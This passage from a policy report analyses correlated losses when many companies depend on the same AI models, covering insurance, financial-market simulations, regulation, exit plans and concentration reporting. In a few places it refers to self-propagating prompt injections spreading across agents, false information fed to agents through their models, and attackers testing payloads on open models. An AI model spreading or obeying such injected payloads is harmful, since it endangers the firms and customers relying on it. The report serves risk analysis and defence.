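An insurer can spread losses that strike its customers separately. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its payments will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the companies depend on one model and fail together, it will pay $1 billion once in 100 years on average and nothing in the other years. The average annual payment is the same, but the insurer needs access to $1 billion rather than $20 million.

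Trout and colleagues divide these shared losses into three types.

| Type of loss | Example | Would different models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | A developer releases a faulty model | Yes, for companies that can switch |
| Single point of failure | A large cloud company has an outage | Only if a model runs elsewhere |
| Correlated loss | A self-propagating injection works on many models | Only where the injection fails |
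| Correlated loss | A court ruling makes all users of agents liable | No |
| Systemic loss | Agents at different companies set off a feedback loop | Uncertain |

By one estimate, three model developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have about 80% of the market, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services on which agents run. Tool protocols and other shared software are also single points of failure. The risk is lower because developers offer several models that fail in different ways, and because most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider. Frequent updates also give old flaws less time to accumulate.

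Much of the risk currently falls under older insurance policies that neither include nor exclude AI, and insurers have not priced it. An insurer may not learn that it has covered a thousand users of the same model until they all file claims. Insurers are responding by excluding some losses, such as those from large outages at a model developer, and by limiting coverage to tens of millions of dollars. Excluded losses fall on the company that bought the policy or on the people it harmed.

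Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they pool incident data and model shared failures. Many of them work for insurers, and the lead author's company specialises in AI risks, so they have an interest in that market. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen a self-propagating injection cause a major loss. Insurers would have to price such an event using scenarios rather than past claims.

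### Two financial models of shared dependence

Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, simulated the reserve needed to cover unusually bad outcomes. A group of 256 independent agents needed $153 per agent, or about $39,000 in total, while 256 agents on one base model needed $782 per agent, or about $200,000. These figures are illustrative, and the difference comes from the assumption that agents on the same model tend to fail together. They also argue that no reserve can make up for irreversible harm, so they want limits on shared dependence before anything goes wrong.

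Kohli's simulation of financial markets leads to a different conclusion. Its agents manage clients' investments using opinions from a few model suppliers, while separate automatic rules sell shares when prices become volatile or a client's losses grow. The simulation combines these agents with real share returns from 1990 to 2022. When agents managed 5% of the market, they pushed the whole market down by about 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

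Concentration among the suppliers did not make that fall worse. When agents share an opinion, they mostly sell one company's shares to buy another's, so their trades crowd into individual shares but largely cancel out across the market. The automatic rules cause the market-wide selling because they react to the same price movements whichever model an agent uses. Spreading clients over more suppliers changed the fall by only 0.2%. Varying the rules, staggering the trades and adding a brake on total selling together cut it by 63%.

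Concentration mattered much more when false information reached the agents through their models.

| Source of the false information | Largest market fall it caused |
|---|---|
| One supplier with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| One supplier with 40% of agents | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal suppliers | 0.19% |
| All suppliers at once | 1.2 to 1.3%, however many there were |

As in the outbreak calculations, using many suppliers limits the damage from an attack that affects one of them, but not from an attack that affects them all.

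The two studies recommend different remedies partly because they place the shared weakness in different parts of the system. Nagaraj and Lee place it in the model, while in Kohli's simulation the worst market-wide losses come from the software around it. Neither study reports observed losses. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which no participant can see the whole system, so it is hard to know which assumption fits a real company.

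*Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) adds that a market responds to trades regardless of which models produced them. Two funds with different systems can still buy and sell the same shares if they read the same news and pursue similar goals, and a regulator that counted only suppliers would miss this overlap.

### What regulators have said and required

Financial authorities have described the danger more specifically than the remedy. According to Kohli, in 2024 the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund named concentration and similar behaviour among AI systems as possible threats to financial stability. The Bank of England and the international association of securities regulators did the same in 2025.

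Some existing rules cover dependence on suppliers, though they were not written for language models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to assess their reliance on technology suppliers and to have exit strategies for services that support critical functions. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, but Trout and colleagues note that much of the information will go only to the authorities. Insurers and customers will therefore learn little from these reports about which failures companies share.

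In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review (2026) examined the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services. According to Reed and colleagues, it warned that regulators might be unable to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decision. British financial rules hold named managers responsible, but those managers may not know about a weakness that the model's developer introduced. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funds, want regulation to cover developers and other suppliers as well as the firms that use AI. A parliamentary committee has also called for AI scenarios in financial stress tests, a proposal that Trout and colleagues support.

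### Exit plans and second suppliers

An exit plan sets out how a company would move to another model if it lost its usual one. It helps when a developer has an outage, withdraws a model or takes weeks to fix a flaw. It is too slow to stop a payload that spreads within minutes, and it works only if the company has already tested the replacement.

A backup plan that works for one company may also fail when everybody uses it at once. If a supplier with 40% of the market went down and its customers moved to the others, the remaining suppliers would have to handle two-thirds more work, or 130% more if the failed supplier had 56.6%. Regulators could test for this by asking each firm which backup supplier it plans to use, since one firm's plan does not show how many others intend to use the same one.

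Requiring a second supplier in daily use goes further, because part of the company keeps working from the first minute of a failure. The objection to mandated diversity is also strongest here, because a company forced to move half its agents may have to choose a model that resists injection less well, as in the earlier example of moving from Claude Opus 5 to GLM-5.3. Under a rule that counts suppliers, this would count as an improvement. Kohli lists ways to make models' behaviour less correlated among the problems that *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* left open, so regulators cannot simply require developers to supply equally good models with different weaknesses.

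A limit on market share, like the one Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems, has the same problem on a larger scale. In the fast-worm example, even a 40% limit would not be enough, and a 24% limit would force many companies off the model they consider safest. A narrower rule could require a second model only for tasks where one compromised agent cannot do serious harm alone, such as approving a payment jointly with another agent. The second model would still have to pass a minimum test of resistance.

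### Concentration reporting and support for open models

Reporting which model it runs is easier for a company than adding a second supplier. A company knows which model it runs but not how many others run it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes the same point about trading signals. In its simulation, a moderate increase in reliance on a shared signal greatly raised the chance that two firms would lose money together. Only somebody who collects reports from many firms can see such an increase.

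Reports that listed only brand names would miss a shared base model, gateway or cloud host. Regulators would also need to agree on what to count, because chatbot market shares differ widely depending on the measure. Supplier concentration is also a poor predictor of some losses. Across 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that it explained essentially none of the differences in later market-wide falls, while an index based on agents' actual trades explained 56%. A public register would help attackers find the most valuable target, so regulators should publish totals and keep individual firms' entries confidential. With these precautions, the case for reporting is stronger than the case for any of the other three proposals, because reporting forces nobody onto a weaker model and would supply figures that the others need.

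Public support for open models could add suppliers and make exit plans more credible. It could also make attacks easier to prepare, since anyone can download an open model and test payloads on it without the developer noticing. When the developer fixes a flaw, nobody can make every user install the new version. Some open models have also been easy targets, including the Qwen model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Funding the testing and hardening of open models would address that weakness, but subsidies for using them would expose more agents to it.
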